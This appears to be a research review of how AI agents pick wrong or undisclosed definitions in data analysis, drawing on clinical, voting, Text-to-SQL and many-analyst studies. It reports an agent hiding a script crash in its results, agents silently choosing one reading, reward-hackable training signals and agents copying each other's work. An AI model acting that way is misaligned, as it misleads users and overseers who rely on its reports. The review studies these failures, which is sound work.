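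The code ran correctly but defined the population wrongly, selecting a different group from the one in the original study. The error is mild, because a careful human analyst might have defined the population the same way without explicit boundaries. The researchers had taken the outcome definitions from the original paper's abstract, and they recommend that anyone using an agent spell out such boundaries.

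Leaving out these eyes hardly changed the results. In the original analysis, the hazard ratio was 1.434 per five letters, meaning that each five extra letters of vision at the start multiplied the rate of reaching 70 letters by 1.434. Five of the runs with the smaller cohort reported a ratio of 1.075 per single letter, which is 1.436 per five letters (1.075^5). The median time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years in all the finished analyses. Because the results were so similar, nobody could have found the error by looking at them. The same error could matter much more in a small study, or in one where many patients sit exactly on the boundary.

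Repeating the analysis would not have exposed the error either. In all three Code runs, the agent wrote nearly identical plans with the same gaps and then made the same boundary error. A user who ran the agent three times and saw 5,794 each time might well have taken the agreement as confirmation.

When the researchers asked Claude about the published study without attaching any files, it gave the correct cohort size of 5,978, possibly with the help of a web search. But in the analyses, it reported whatever number its code had computed.

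### A good plan and code that strayed from it

A detailed plan mostly solved the boundary problem. Seven of the eight finished runs that received one had the right cohort. (The paper's text credits all eight, but its run-by-run results list 5,809 eyes for one of them.)

In several runs, the agent then made a different error by including the number of injections in the Cox model, the regression that produces the hazard ratios. The plan contained an instruction to leave it out and the reason for doing so. In four of the eight runs, the hazard ratio for starting vision was between 1.219 and 1.264 instead of 1.434.

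The injection count matters because an eye receives injections during the study, and doctors decide on them partly by how the eye is doing. A model that adjusts for the count compares eyes that started with different vision but have had the same number of injections so far, which is a different estimand from the one in the plan. The plan had the right definition, so this was an implementation error. A reader who sees only the ratio of 1.22 can't tell which kind of error produced it.

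The table shows a selection of runs for the 70-letter outcome.

| Run | Eyes | Hazard ratio per five letters | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original analysis | 5,978 | 1.434 | – |
| Broad aim, Chat 1 | 5,794 | None | Most precise plan, but the script crashed |
| Broad aim, Code 1 to 3 | 5,794 | 1.436 (converted) | Same boundary error every time |
| Broad aim, Cowork 1 | 5,978 | 1.427 | Least specific plan, most accurate cohorts |
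| Broad aim, Cowork 2 | 5,978 | 1.329 | Most detailed plan, but the code ignored part of it |
| Supplied plan, Chat 2 | 5,978 | 1.219 | Injection count included |
| Supplied plan, Code 2 | 5,978 | 1.436 | Closest to the original overall |
| Supplied plan, Cowork 2 | 5,809 | 1.261 | Follow-up split into too many intervals |

Better plans did not lead to better code. Chat 1 correctly planned to treat starting vision as a continuous number in steps of five letters, but its script sorted vision into categories and crashed. The agent then fixed the script and reported the new results without mentioning the crash. Cowork 2 planned to exclude the injection count and then included it. Cowork 1 had the vaguest plan and nearly matched the original. Nine plans are too few to conclude that planning makes no difference, but they show that a reviewer who reads only the plan can approve an analysis the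 agent didn't run.

The last run in the table had the most misleading fault, because a bug made its model look better than the original. The agent reported a concordance of 0.867, compared with 0.749 for the original model. Concordance is the share of comparable pairs of eyes for which a model correctly predicts which one reaches the outcome first, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The agent had switched from the programming language R to Python and split the eyes' follow-up periods into 83,088 rows of data instead of 35,949, which inflated the score. The agent also found that patients with better vision at the start kept good vision for less time, the reverse of the original result. It called this paradoxical and wrote a confident explanation for it.

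Another run concluded that one drug worked better than another for reaching 70 letters, although the original study found no such effect. Otherwise, the agent copied its numbers into the text accurately in nearly every run. The researchers rated eight of the 17 written summaries as fully satisfactory, seven as having minor issues and two as seriously flawed.

The original analysis had flaws too. A Cox model assumes that each hazard ratio stays constant over time, and later tests showed that several important variables broke this assumption. The code also treated eyes as independent even when two belonged to the same patient. Both are faults in the statistical method that can distort the estimates and their uncertainty. Claude repeated them in the main experiment. It checked the assumption only when the researchers later told it to, and then did so in 17 of 18 runs. An agent could therefore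 match the original analysis exactly and still produce a faulty one. But using the injection count, which the plan excluded, was still an error, and so was the inflated concordance.

The study covers one model and one pre-cleaned dataset. With messier data, the agent would probably have to choose more definitions itself.

### Voting by mail after the rules changed

In January 2026, the political scientist Andy Hall had Claude Code replicate and extend a 2020 paper he had co-written on how turnout and party vote shares change when a county mails a ballot to every voter. In an interview in the Niskanen Center's *Can AI vibe research replace social science*, Hall says he first gave Claude the paper and its replication files and asked for a plan that Claude Code could follow. Claude Code then reproduced the old results and added the 2020, 2022 and 2024 elections in less than an hour.

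*How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper* (Straus and Hall, 2026) compares Claude Code's extension of a study of mail voting with the same extension done by hand by Graham Straus, a doctoral student. Claude Code replicated the original estimates exactly. Its main new estimate was that mail voting raised the Democratic vote share by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.4 in Straus's version. For turnout, Claude Code estimated 2.6 points and Straus 2.3.

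In one error, Claude Code based turnout only on votes for president, which dropped some elections from the analysis. Straus and Hall accept that this definition could be defensible elsewhere, but the task was to extend a paper that defined turnout differently.

Claude Code made a more serious error in identifying which California counties had universal mail voting. The original paper treated a county as having it from the time the county adopted a state law called the Voter's Choice Act. That worked until 2018. In 2020, because of COVID, California guaranteed every voter a mail ballot, and it later made this permanent. Claude Code kept using the adoption dates, so it counted some counties as having no universal mail voting in elections where every voter there received a mail ballot.

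Claude Code got the adoption date right for 29 of 30 counties, and Straus had also got the remaining date wrong at first. But after 2018, the adoption date no longer measured whether a county voted by mail. Checking the dates against official records would not have exposed this problem, and the audit's own summary counts this part of the work as a success.

When Straus counted all California counties as voting by mail from 2020, the estimated effect on the Democratic vote share rose from 0.4 to 0.9 points. The standard errors are 0.3 and 0.4 points, so chance could explain much of the difference. Utah and Washington already had universal mail voting by 2020, so the correct definition left no counties without it to compare against in the later elections. The three added elections could therefore provide little evidence about the effect of mail voting.

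Claude Code skipped a test that might have revealed this. Hall's instructions asked it to check whether the effects differed before and after 2018. Straus ran the test using the adoption dates. In the version that allows each county a straight-line trend, adopting the law raised turnout by 2.3 points in the earlier period, but the effect was 2.2 points smaller after 2018, leaving almost none. In the other two versions, it shrank by 1.3 and 1.8 points. The effect would be expected to shrink if the comparison counties had also begun mailing ballots to everyone, although later adopters may also have differed in other ways.

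Some choices were harder to classify. Claude Code counted Evan McMullin, an independent who ran for the Senate in Utah in 2022, as a Democrat, while Straus left that race out. Either choice is defensible, depending on whether the measure is meant to capture support for the Democratic Party or for the Republican's main opponent.

Claude Code's remaining faults were incomplete data and poor records of where the data came from, not wrong definitions. It failed to collect several races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington, which helps explain why it had 2,376 observations for vote share and Straus had 2,609. Its entirely new analyses were much weaker than the extension. In one, the text described a sample limited to California counties that eventually adopted the law, but the code explicitly included others.

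AI has improved a great deal since that test. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) write that the January task "now feels almost trivial". They also find that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published. This is good evidence that AI has become better at planning research, but it does not show whether an agent would notice that a variable has lost its meaning halfway through the data.

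### Accurate statements about doubtful measures

In the voting study, the experts could compare an extension with a known original. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder case, a system that chooses its own analyses. Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, receives a dataset and a broad research goal. It works for up to 12 hours, switching between analysing data and reading papers, and writes up its findings. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers.

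Scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. They judged 47 of the 55 statements based on data analysis (85.5%) to be accurate, along with 23 of the 28 based on published literature (82.1%) and 11 of the 19 that interpreted the results (57.9%). With only 19 interpretations in the sample, their true accuracy rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

The drop from 85.5% to 57.9% doesn't fully support the conclusion that Kosmos measures things well and then misreads the results, because a wrong definition can pass both of the audit's checks. For a data statement, the scientists tried to reproduce the claim with their own analysis, without seeing Kosmos's code. For an interpretation, they assumed that the results were correct and judged only whether the conclusion followed. If Kosmos builds a poor measure and reports its value correctly, the value is reproducible, and a sensible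 conclusion can follow from it.

Mitchener and colleagues partly acknowledge this problem. They write that the audit did not test whether Kosmos chose the most informative analyses, and that Kosmos tends to invent "unorthodox quantitative metrics" that are often statistically sound but hard to interpret. The 85.5% figure is best read as a rate of correct computation.

One of their examples does involve a wrong definition. Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and found higher levels of certain nucleotides, which cells can recycle from existing parts or build from scratch. To test whether the mice were building more, Kosmos checked whether nucleotide levels rose and fell with levels of the raw materials. It found no strong link and ruled out new production. But the data only showed how much of each chemical was present at one moment, and finding the rate of production requires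 measurements over time. The data agents in Mahmud and Kandogan's study made the same kind of mistake when they looked for "sustained" delinquency in single rows.

Kosmos did the computation very well. Its estimates of how much the 15 most affected chemicals had changed were almost identical to those of the scientists who first analysed the data. That agreement supports the finding that the levels changed, but the question about production needed different data.

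In a study of Alzheimer's disease, Kosmos investigated when the extracellular matrix, the material that surrounds cells, begins to break down. It picked ten proteins, averaged their levels and looked for the point where the average started to fall. The human team then found a similar decline in another dataset, using a score built in the same way. This is useful evidence that the decline is real, but weaker evidence that these ten proteins represent the matrix as a whole, because both analyses relied on the same choice.

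The published examples of rejected statements involve other kinds of error. In one, Kosmos reported a strong correlation because of a bug that mixed up the values for some of the mice. In another, it presented a difference in the share of one group of fats as a way of adapting to cold. The share was 31.0% in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm, but untreated mice had 30.6%, which was not significantly different from either group, so the scientist rejected the conclusion as overdrawn. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that many of the bad interpretations arose because Kosmos treated statistically significant results as scientifically important.

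### Open-ended projects and everyday research

Agents also do whole projects that have no reference analysis, so graders have to judge the work by general standards. Hughes and Alexander built and checked an automatic grader using 40 undergraduate projects that two people had marked. They then had seven models produce five projects each with open data from the City of Toronto. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 85% and GPT-4o averaged 32%, compared with about 80% for a good undergraduate.

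Measurement was one of the categories with consistently lower marks. It required a model to explain how something in the world becomes an entry in a dataset, such as how a crime becomes a row in a police table. The category was worth only 2 of the 45 points, so a project could score zero on it and still get 96% overall. Projects also lost points for problems unrelated to measurement, such as broken citations and vague abstracts. The measurement category rewarded explaining the data well, which is different from choosing the right measure for a question. The models also picked their own topics, so they could choose questions that were easy to answer with the data. The low marks suggest a weakness, but they don't show how many projects used a wrong definition.

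Epoch AI's tests are closer to ordinary research work, because the graders applied the standards they use for their own employees. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including short research reports, interactive data tools and the design of experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, about as much context as a new employee would get, one attempt per task and no human help.

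The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues caution that this does not mean the work was 65% finished, because the unmet requirements are often the harder ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these outputs if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment. Many of their faults, such as a cluttered chart and research ideas that never became workable experiments, did not involve wrong definitions.

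GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment contains a wrong definition, because Astra counted runs cut short by the pilot's low token budget as evidence of what the models could not do. Suppose, for example, that a model attempts 100 problems, gets 60 right and 18 wrong, and runs out of tokens on the other 22. Its score is 60% if the unfinished problems count as failures and 77% (60 of 78) if they are excluded. The higher figure isn't reliable either, because the problems that use up the budget are probably harder than the rest. The only good fix is to raise the budget and rerun those problems, which takes little compute at the pilot stage.

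Newer models have not removed the need for such checks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November none of six models met Epoch's standard on any task drawn from its own work. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center. In research tasks, the models often reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

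Princeton researchers saw a habit similar to the reliance on first attempts when an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 carried out two machine-learning projects. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), the agent settled on hypotheses too early and rarely went back when a method failed, and the scientists whose research questions it used scored its papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

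## Why do models settle on the wrong definition?

The best-supported explanation is that the model often lacks the definition it needs and picks one without asking or mentioning the choice. Experiments support both parts of this explanation, while the evidence for three other proposed causes is weaker or covers only some situations.

| Proposed cause | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The definition is not in the data | Shown by experiment | Models often misapply definitions that they do have |
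| The model picks a reading instead of asking | Shown by experiment | It does not always pick the commonest or simplest reading |
| It commits early and does not revise | Shown by experiment in conversations, suggested by error analysis in long analyses | The largest experiment used models from 2025 or earlier |
| It follows the usual form of a method and drops a stated exception | Suggested by error analysis | The same errors have other possible explanations |
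| Training rewards matching answers, not justified definitions | Conjecture, although experiments confirm the flaw in the rewards | A stricter reward did not produce a better agent |

### The definition is not in the data

*EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,066 questions from one company's query logs, in areas such as finance, treasury and human resources. For 96% of them, the question and the schema (the description of the database's tables and columns) do not contain enough information for a correct answer. The best of eight systems, Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 6.8% correctly with only the question and schema, 15.9% with long company documents, and 21.4% with short notes in which experts had picked out the relevant rules.

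Human experts also answered a sample of 212 questions.

| | Question and schema | With company documents | With expert notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 6.1% | 14.6% | 20.3% |
| Human experts | 33.5% | 46.2% | 84.0% |

The notes raised the experts' score by 50 points and the agent's by only 14. Missing definitions therefore explain most of the experts' errors but a much smaller part of the agent's. The agent's other failures include ordinary coding mistakes, since the correct queries are long. In finance, which makes up a third of the benchmark, the eight systems averaged close to zero even with the notes. A broken answer key probably isn't the reason, because the experts scored 84%. If the sample had the same mix of topics as the benchmark, they must have answered at least half of the finance questions correctly to reach that score.

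*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) isolated the effect of written definitions by testing three models on 99 usable questions about a retail database, once with only the schema and once with an added document of about 9,000 characters that defined the business terms. With the document, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 67.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 46.5% to 68.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 45.5% to 68.7% for GPT-5.4.

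The database records stock levels daily. Without the document's rule on stock levels, models often added up the daily records, so a shop with ten items on the shelf for 1,000 days would appear to hold 10,000.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, a company that sells software for managing such definitions. They also deliberately included questions that depend on the dataset's conventions, so the gain could be smaller elsewhere. It is harder to dispute that the document helped overall, because nothing else changed between the two conditions. With the document, Opus got 22 more questions right but failed 5 that it had answered correctly without it.

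A list of definitions can also include entries for terms that have no definition. In *GROUND* (2026), a system for business data, the entry for customer lifetime value reads: "Not defined in the semantic layer. Do not invent a formula." This kind of instruction is meant to stop an agent from making up a definition, as Mahmud and Kandogan's agent did when it invented a threshold for "reportable" transactions.

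### The model chooses without asking

A model that lacks a definition could ask for it or report the result under each plausible reading. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, tested whether models report each reading. They wrote 204 sets of three requests that differ in a single phrase. In one set, a request asks for the "average rental price per day", which could mean the average of each film's daily price or the average price divided by the average rental duration. The other two requests each specify one of these calculations. For two $6 films, one rented for two days and the other for six, the first calculation gives $2.00 a day and the second gives $1.50.

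This design distinguishes a model that cannot compute a reading from one that can but leaves it out. The four models answered between 80% and 98% of the specific requests correctly. But even in sets where a model got both specific requests right, it often gave only one answer to the open request. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave both answers in 58% of these sets, GPT-6 Sol in 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 31% and GPT-6 Luna in 15%. The prompt included instructions to state important assumptions and add queries for other readings, so these rates are probably lower in ordinary use.

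It is less clear how models choose a reading. In 61 sets about ties and counting, they mostly took the reading that benchmark authors usually take, such as counting rows instead of distinct customers. That reading also needs a simpler query, so it is unclear whether the models were following habit or preferring simplicity. The pattern reversed on real questions about ties and counting from the BIRD benchmark, where 37 answers matched the benchmark's reading and 90 matched the other. For one question about patients, the benchmark counted 1,924 lab records, while all four models counted 45 patients. *ConDABench* (2025) suggests that a model takes whichever reading its training makes slightly more probable, but this remains a conjecture.

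Models answer vague requests much more accurately when they can ask questions. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 171 vague database requests that it could solve once it had every clarification. It answered 22.8% correctly in a single step and 74.3% when it could explore the database and question a simulated user, though exploration accounts for some of that gain. A second test varied only the number of questions the model had to ask, and accuracy rose from 64.9% with two questions to 88.9% with ten. Many of the later questions were about unimportant details or things the user could not answer.

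When the agent decided how many questions to ask, it averaged 2.3 per request, although the requests had an average of 3.6 ambiguities. In 40.4% of cases, it gave the right answer without asking about every ambiguity. These cases count as successes, but a user who meant something else by the same words would have received a wrong answer.

Agents may also ask about the wrong gaps. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the goals, context or constraints of 48 computer tasks ambiguous or removed them. When constraints were unclear or missing, agents finished almost as often as with full instructions, but their compliance with those constraints fell by 73 points. Some of this drop was inevitable, since an agent can obey an unstated rule only by luck. A more informative result is that answers to the agents' questions would mainly have helped them complete unfinished tasks and would have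 prevented few violations. Getting stuck gives an agent an obvious reason to ask, but it may not notice that anything is missing if it can finish under the wrong rule.

### Early commitment

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, including database queries, average performance fell from 90% when models got the whole instruction at once to 65% when they got it in pieces. The models guessed missing details early, gave full answers too soon and then relied too much on those answers.

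In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the drop comes from a gap between what users mean and what models infer, rather than from a lack of ability. They reduced the drop with a method designed to close that gap. Their explanation changes what the best remedy might be, but they do not dispute that the drop occurs.

Newer models still commit early in some cases. When Li and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.8 to list its questions before asking any, it planned 4.1 on average and asked 3.3. After a few answers, it often became confident enough to write the query without asking the rest. The researchers then added software that blocked the final query until the model had asked or explicitly dropped every question. The share of ambiguities it asked about rose from 80.8% to 87.5%. Accuracy rose from 79.5% to 81.3% on this set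 of requests but fell from 69.8% to 67.1% on another, so the extra questions did not reliably improve the answers.

Most of the evidence on long analyses without a user consists of individual cases. *DAComp* (2025) describes an agent whose plan left out two required data sources. The agent analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838, and every later step used the incomplete sample. The cascade errors in LongDS-Bench follow the same pattern. Such cases show that early mistakes can last, but not how often agents notice and correct them.

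### Dropped exceptions

In several runs of the clinical study, the agent put the injection count back into a model after the plan had excluded it. Analysts routinely adjust for such variables, so the agent may have reproduced the usual method and lost the exception. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) reports similar errors in question answering, where models ignored restrictions such as "second win" or "as of 2017" and gave the first, latest or most common answer.

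The error analysis by Liao and colleagues is also consistent with this explanation. Among 982 failures of one model, Qwen 3.6 Max, 54.6% mainly involved a wrong filter. This category includes missing conditions, unnecessary conditions and wrong codes, so the share of dropped exceptions is unknown.

In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, a simulated user clarified an ambiguous request, and the models then either rewrote the whole request or kept the original and added the user's choice as one sentence. With the added sentence, they computed 80.7% of the answers correctly. Rewriting lowered this by 8.5 or 10.5 percentage points, depending on the method. The rewrites usually kept the user's choice but lost something else, such as a formula or an output column.

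Agents restate requests whenever they write a plan or a summary, so they may lose requirements in the same way. If models lose requirements because they copy a familiar pattern, they should lose unusual requirements more often than usual ones, but the experiment does not show that they do.

### What training rewards

Developers often train database agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many queries and earns a reward when a result matches the reference answer. Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026) show in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* how this training can reward a wrong definition. Their agent had to count the distinct customers who bought a grocery product, but it counted orders. Each buyer in the database had placed one order, so both counts were 10 and the query earned the full reward. On an altered copy of the database, the correct answer was 12, but the agent's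 query returned 15.

In a test of 1,814 deliberately faulty queries, 29.5% received full marks under the usual reward. Checking the results on hidden copies of the database cut this to 16.8%. But when Rai and colleagues trained a small model with a version of this stricter reward, it answered 8.4% of test questions correctly, compared with 11.7% under the usual one. The results varied widely across three training runs. The two rewards also disagreed on only 5% to 7% of attempts, so the stricter one had little chance to make a difference.

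*Reward Blindness* (Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if queries with a certain error earn the same average reward as queries without it, training has no systematic tendency to remove the error. In the paper's simulation, errors that never changed the output stayed at 20% after 2,000 training steps, while errors that usually changed it fell to 0.4%. The result applies to a wrong definition only when that definition happens to give the right number on the training data. If it gives a different number, the reward penalises it, and the model learns the definition used in the reference answer, whether or not that definition is a good one.

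None of this is direct evidence that rewards made the large commercial models choose silently. *CLEAT* (2026) shows that training can encourage asking, since its agent asked before answering 85.6% of vague instructions. But this does not prove that earlier training caused the commercial models' habit.

### When asking pays

Asking about everything would waste people's time. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose that an agent should ask when the expected improvement in the outcome is worth more than the cost of the question. In the simplest case, let p be the chance that the agent's guess is right, L the cost of a wrong definition and c the cost of asking. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

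(1 − p) × L > c.

Suppose the agent has a 70% chance of being right, a wrong definition would waste 10 hours, and asking a question takes 1 hour. Guessing then wastes 0.3 × 10 = 3 hours on average, so asking saves 2 hours. Asking saves time whenever the agent's chance of being right is below 1 − c/L, where c is the time a question takes and L is the time a wrong definition would waste. Here that threshold is 90%. If a mistake would waste only 1 hour, guessing wastes 0.3 hours on average and the agent should go ahead. A fixed confidence threshold treats both cases the same because it ignores how much time a mistake would waste.

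An overconfident agent puts its own estimate of p into the rule. If it believes it has a 95% chance of being right, it expects to lose 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 hours by guessing and does not ask, but the true expected loss is still 3 hours. An agent that has not noticed the choice is in effect certain of its reading, so it expects no loss and will not ask, however large L is. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) is useful here because it separates research agents that make an explicit assumption from those that are unaware of the ambiguity.

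Choosing the wrong definition does no immediate harm if every plausible definition gives the same answer on the data. In *AskWise*, Liang, Mei and Fan (2026) built an assistant that runs the competing queries and asks only about choices that can change the result. In their simulated sales tasks, returning the first answer without asking gave a wrong result in 580 of 1,920 cases. Asking about everything always led to the right answer, but 79% of the questions were irrelevant.

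Queries that give the same result on today's data can give different results after the data is corrected. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a pending order has no recorded amount, so total revenue is $100 with or without pending orders. If someone later fills in $50, the total becomes $150 with pending orders and stays $100 without them. They therefore also run the queries on possible corrections to the data.

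A model can also show both answers. Xu and colleagues built a method that first decides whether a request is ambiguous and then computes each reading separately. In simulated conversations, this took 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question. The saving matters more when one person supervises several agents, because each question takes attention that another task may need. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) examines this situation.

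### Will better models remove the problem?

Better models can fix only part of the problem because some definitions, like the reporting rules in Mahmud and Kandogan's study, are not in the data. If two retailers have identical tables but only one counts cancelled orders as revenue, a model that calculates revenue the same way for both will be wrong for at least one of them.

The results of Rumiantsau and Fokeev fit this argument. Without the document, the three models scored within 5 points of each other, and the differences were not statistically significant. The models were of similar strength, however, so this is a weak test of the effect of ability. When Li and colleagues gave their agent all the database information at the start, it asked fewer questions and its accuracy fell from 74.3% to 69.6%, so the extra data did not replace the information that only the user had.

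Judgement is more likely to improve. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the larger model in each family reported both readings two to three times as often as the smaller one. *CLEAT*'s success suggests that training models to ask questions could also help. Models could also get much better at applying known rules. Given expert notes, Claude Code answered 20.3% of the company questions, while the human experts answered 84.0%. Claude Code was running on a model from early 2026, so newer models may already have closed some of the gap.

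## When is a definition wrong, and when is it one of several defensible choices?

A definition is wrong if it contradicts the wording of the question or an outside standard that the question relies on, or if it cannot serve the asker's stated purpose. Otherwise, the choice is a fork, a point in an analysis where two or more options are defensible. An analyst needs to correct a wrong definition, but at a fork needs either to get a decision from whoever asked the question or to report the result under each option.

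A choice between defensible definitions can change an answer as much as an error can. When 150 AI agents measured trading volume in the same stock-market fund, those that counted dollars found that it had grown by about 6% a year, while those that counted shares found that it had shrunk by about 5%.

### Three grounds for calling a definition wrong

A definition is easiest to identify as wrong when it contradicts the wording of the question, because the reviewer needs only the question and the code to check. If a user asks for a fatality rate, ranking by total deaths is wrong. If a user asks how long models "stay" on a leaderboard, the time between first and last appearance is the wrong measure for a model that was absent for long periods in between.

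An outside standard is a rule, convention or earlier definition that a question depends on but doesn't spell out. For example, a regulator's rule determines which transactions are "reportable." In the mail-voting study, the standard was the original paper's definition of turnout, which Claude Code did not follow. A formula that violates the standard in one project can be reasonable in another.

A definition can also be wrong because it is useless for the purpose, even if it fits the wording and breaks no rule. For example, the nucleotide levels that Kosmos used were accurate but could not be used to determine a rate of production. A reviewer can object for this reason only if the person asking stated a purpose or the context makes it obvious. If the reviewer invented the purpose, the objection is only a preference.

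Sometimes two options answer different questions. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) use a rubric to sort analytical options. If an option changes the estimand, for example from a total to an amount per unit, they label it a separate estimand and do not count it for or against the original claim.

### Many teams, one dataset

Researchers have measured how much analysts' choices affect results by giving many teams the same data and the same question. In a 2018 study led by Raphael Silberzahn, 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty of the teams found significant evidence of bias, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. The estimated odds of a red card for dark-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times those for light-skinned players.

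A 2022 study led by Nate Breznau had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and the teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the choices the organisers recorded explained only 2.6% of the variation in the teams' results, and 95.2% remained unexplained. In a 2024 study led by Albert Menkveld, 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses about a stock market. The spread between teams' results was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single team's analysis.

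The organisers of such studies may have picked unusually contentious questions. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) avoided this in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* by drawing a stratified random sample of 100 published studies and having at least five analysts re-examine one claim from each. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Effect sizes were less stable, with only 34% of the comparable estimates falling within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. The typical published claim is thus more robust than the red-card study suggests, although all the analysts supported the original claim in only 34 of the 100 cases.

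Defensible choices don't explain all of this disagreement. Aczel and colleagues also list undiscovered errors as a source of variation, alongside ambiguous questions and alternative operationalizations. A count of conflicting results combines these sources, so somebody has to read the individual analyses to separate them.

### Running every defensible analysis

A single analyst can also run a multiverse analysis, which tries every defensible specification and reports how the conclusion varies. A specification is one complete set of analysis choices. The number of specifications grows quickly, from 8 for three choices with two options each to 1,024 for ten such choices.

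A specification curve shows the results in one chart. The analyst sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and draws each with its confidence interval. Below each estimate, a column of marks shows which option the analyst used at each decision point. If all the marks for one option are at the left end of the chart, that option produces low estimates.

The leaderboard question gives a small multiverse of three defensible answers: an average stay of 3.0 months, a mean longest run of 5.25 months and a mean of 6.75 months present. Their range is 3.75 months. Adding the first-to-last span, at 9.75 months, would widen the range to 6.75 months, but the wording of the question rules it out. The analyst has to remove wrong definitions first, because including them in a multiverse exaggerates the uncertainty.

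Someone still has to decide which choices are defensible. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) had a single AI auditor rate the options for each paper, and it acknowledges that different agents might have listed different choices and rated them differently. Gao and Xiao found such disagreement when they had models from two companies assess options for published papers. The models agreed on 74% of the options about estimation but only 60% of those about what to measure and on whom.

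### 150 agents and one market

Gao and Xiao's pilot study repeated the Menkveld design with AI agents. They gave 150 copies of Claude Code about 7 billion rows of data from 2015 to 2024, covering every trade and every change in the best quoted prices for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. One hundred agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in an isolated environment because agents in trial runs had found and copied each other's work.

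The agents tested six hypotheses, each stating that some feature of the market had not changed over the decade. For each one, an agent had to propose a measure, estimate the average change per year and report the uncertainty. The table shows the median result, the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the results) and the choice that explained the most variation.

| Feature | Median change per year | Interquartile range | Most important choice | Variance explained |
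|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06% | 2.43 points | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Quoted spread | −6.21% | 0.43 | Logarithms or levels | 88% |
| Realized spread | 4.75% | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | 5.84% | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility | 3.08% | 0.54 | Logarithms or levels | 21% |
| Price impact | −10.31% | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% |

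Almost all the disagreement about trading volume comes from whether agents measured it in dollars or in shares. The median estimate was +6.1% a year among agents that measured dollars and −4.6% among those that measured shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half of the results differed by at most a quarter of a percentage point. Dollar volume is the number of shares times their price, and SPY's price more than doubled over the decade. If 100 shares change hands at $200 in one year and 80 shares at $400 in a later year, share volume falls by 20% while dollar volume rises by 60%.

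All 150 volume estimates were statistically significant, so significance could not help a reader choose among them. The wording doesn't help either, since "trading volume" commonly means both the number of shares traded and their dollar value. The right measure depends on the asker's purpose. A broker who charges a fee per share needs the share count, while a pension fund that wants to know whether it can sell $50 million of SPY without moving the price needs the dollar value. Once the asker has stated such a purpose, using the other measure is an error.

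One choice in the market efficiency results is harder to defend. In an efficient market, past price changes should not predict the next one, so many agents measured autocorrelation, the degree to which successive changes are related. Some used its absolute value and found a rise of 1.6% a year, while others kept the sign and found a fall of 0.6%. Gao and Xiao treat this as a purely computational choice between valid options. But the benchmark in the agents' instructions was the random walk, which has an autocorrelation of zero. If autocorrelation moves from −0.10 to −0.12, the market has moved further from the benchmark even though the signed measure has fallen. An agent that reads a lower number as greater efficiency would get the direction wrong. The signed measure therefore arguably fails the stated purpose, unless the agent also reports whether autocorrelation was positive or negative.

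In most of the other rows, no single choice dominates. The most important choice explains only 14% of the variance for the realized spread and 21% for volatility. A reviewer looking for one decisive definition will sometimes find it, as with volume, but sometimes the variance comes from many smaller choices that add up.

### Review and imitation

Gao and Xiao then tested whether the agents would come to agree. Two AI evaluators rated each report and criticized its methods, and the agents revised their work. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the interquartile range changed by less than 11% for every hypothesis. Across all six hypotheses, 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it.

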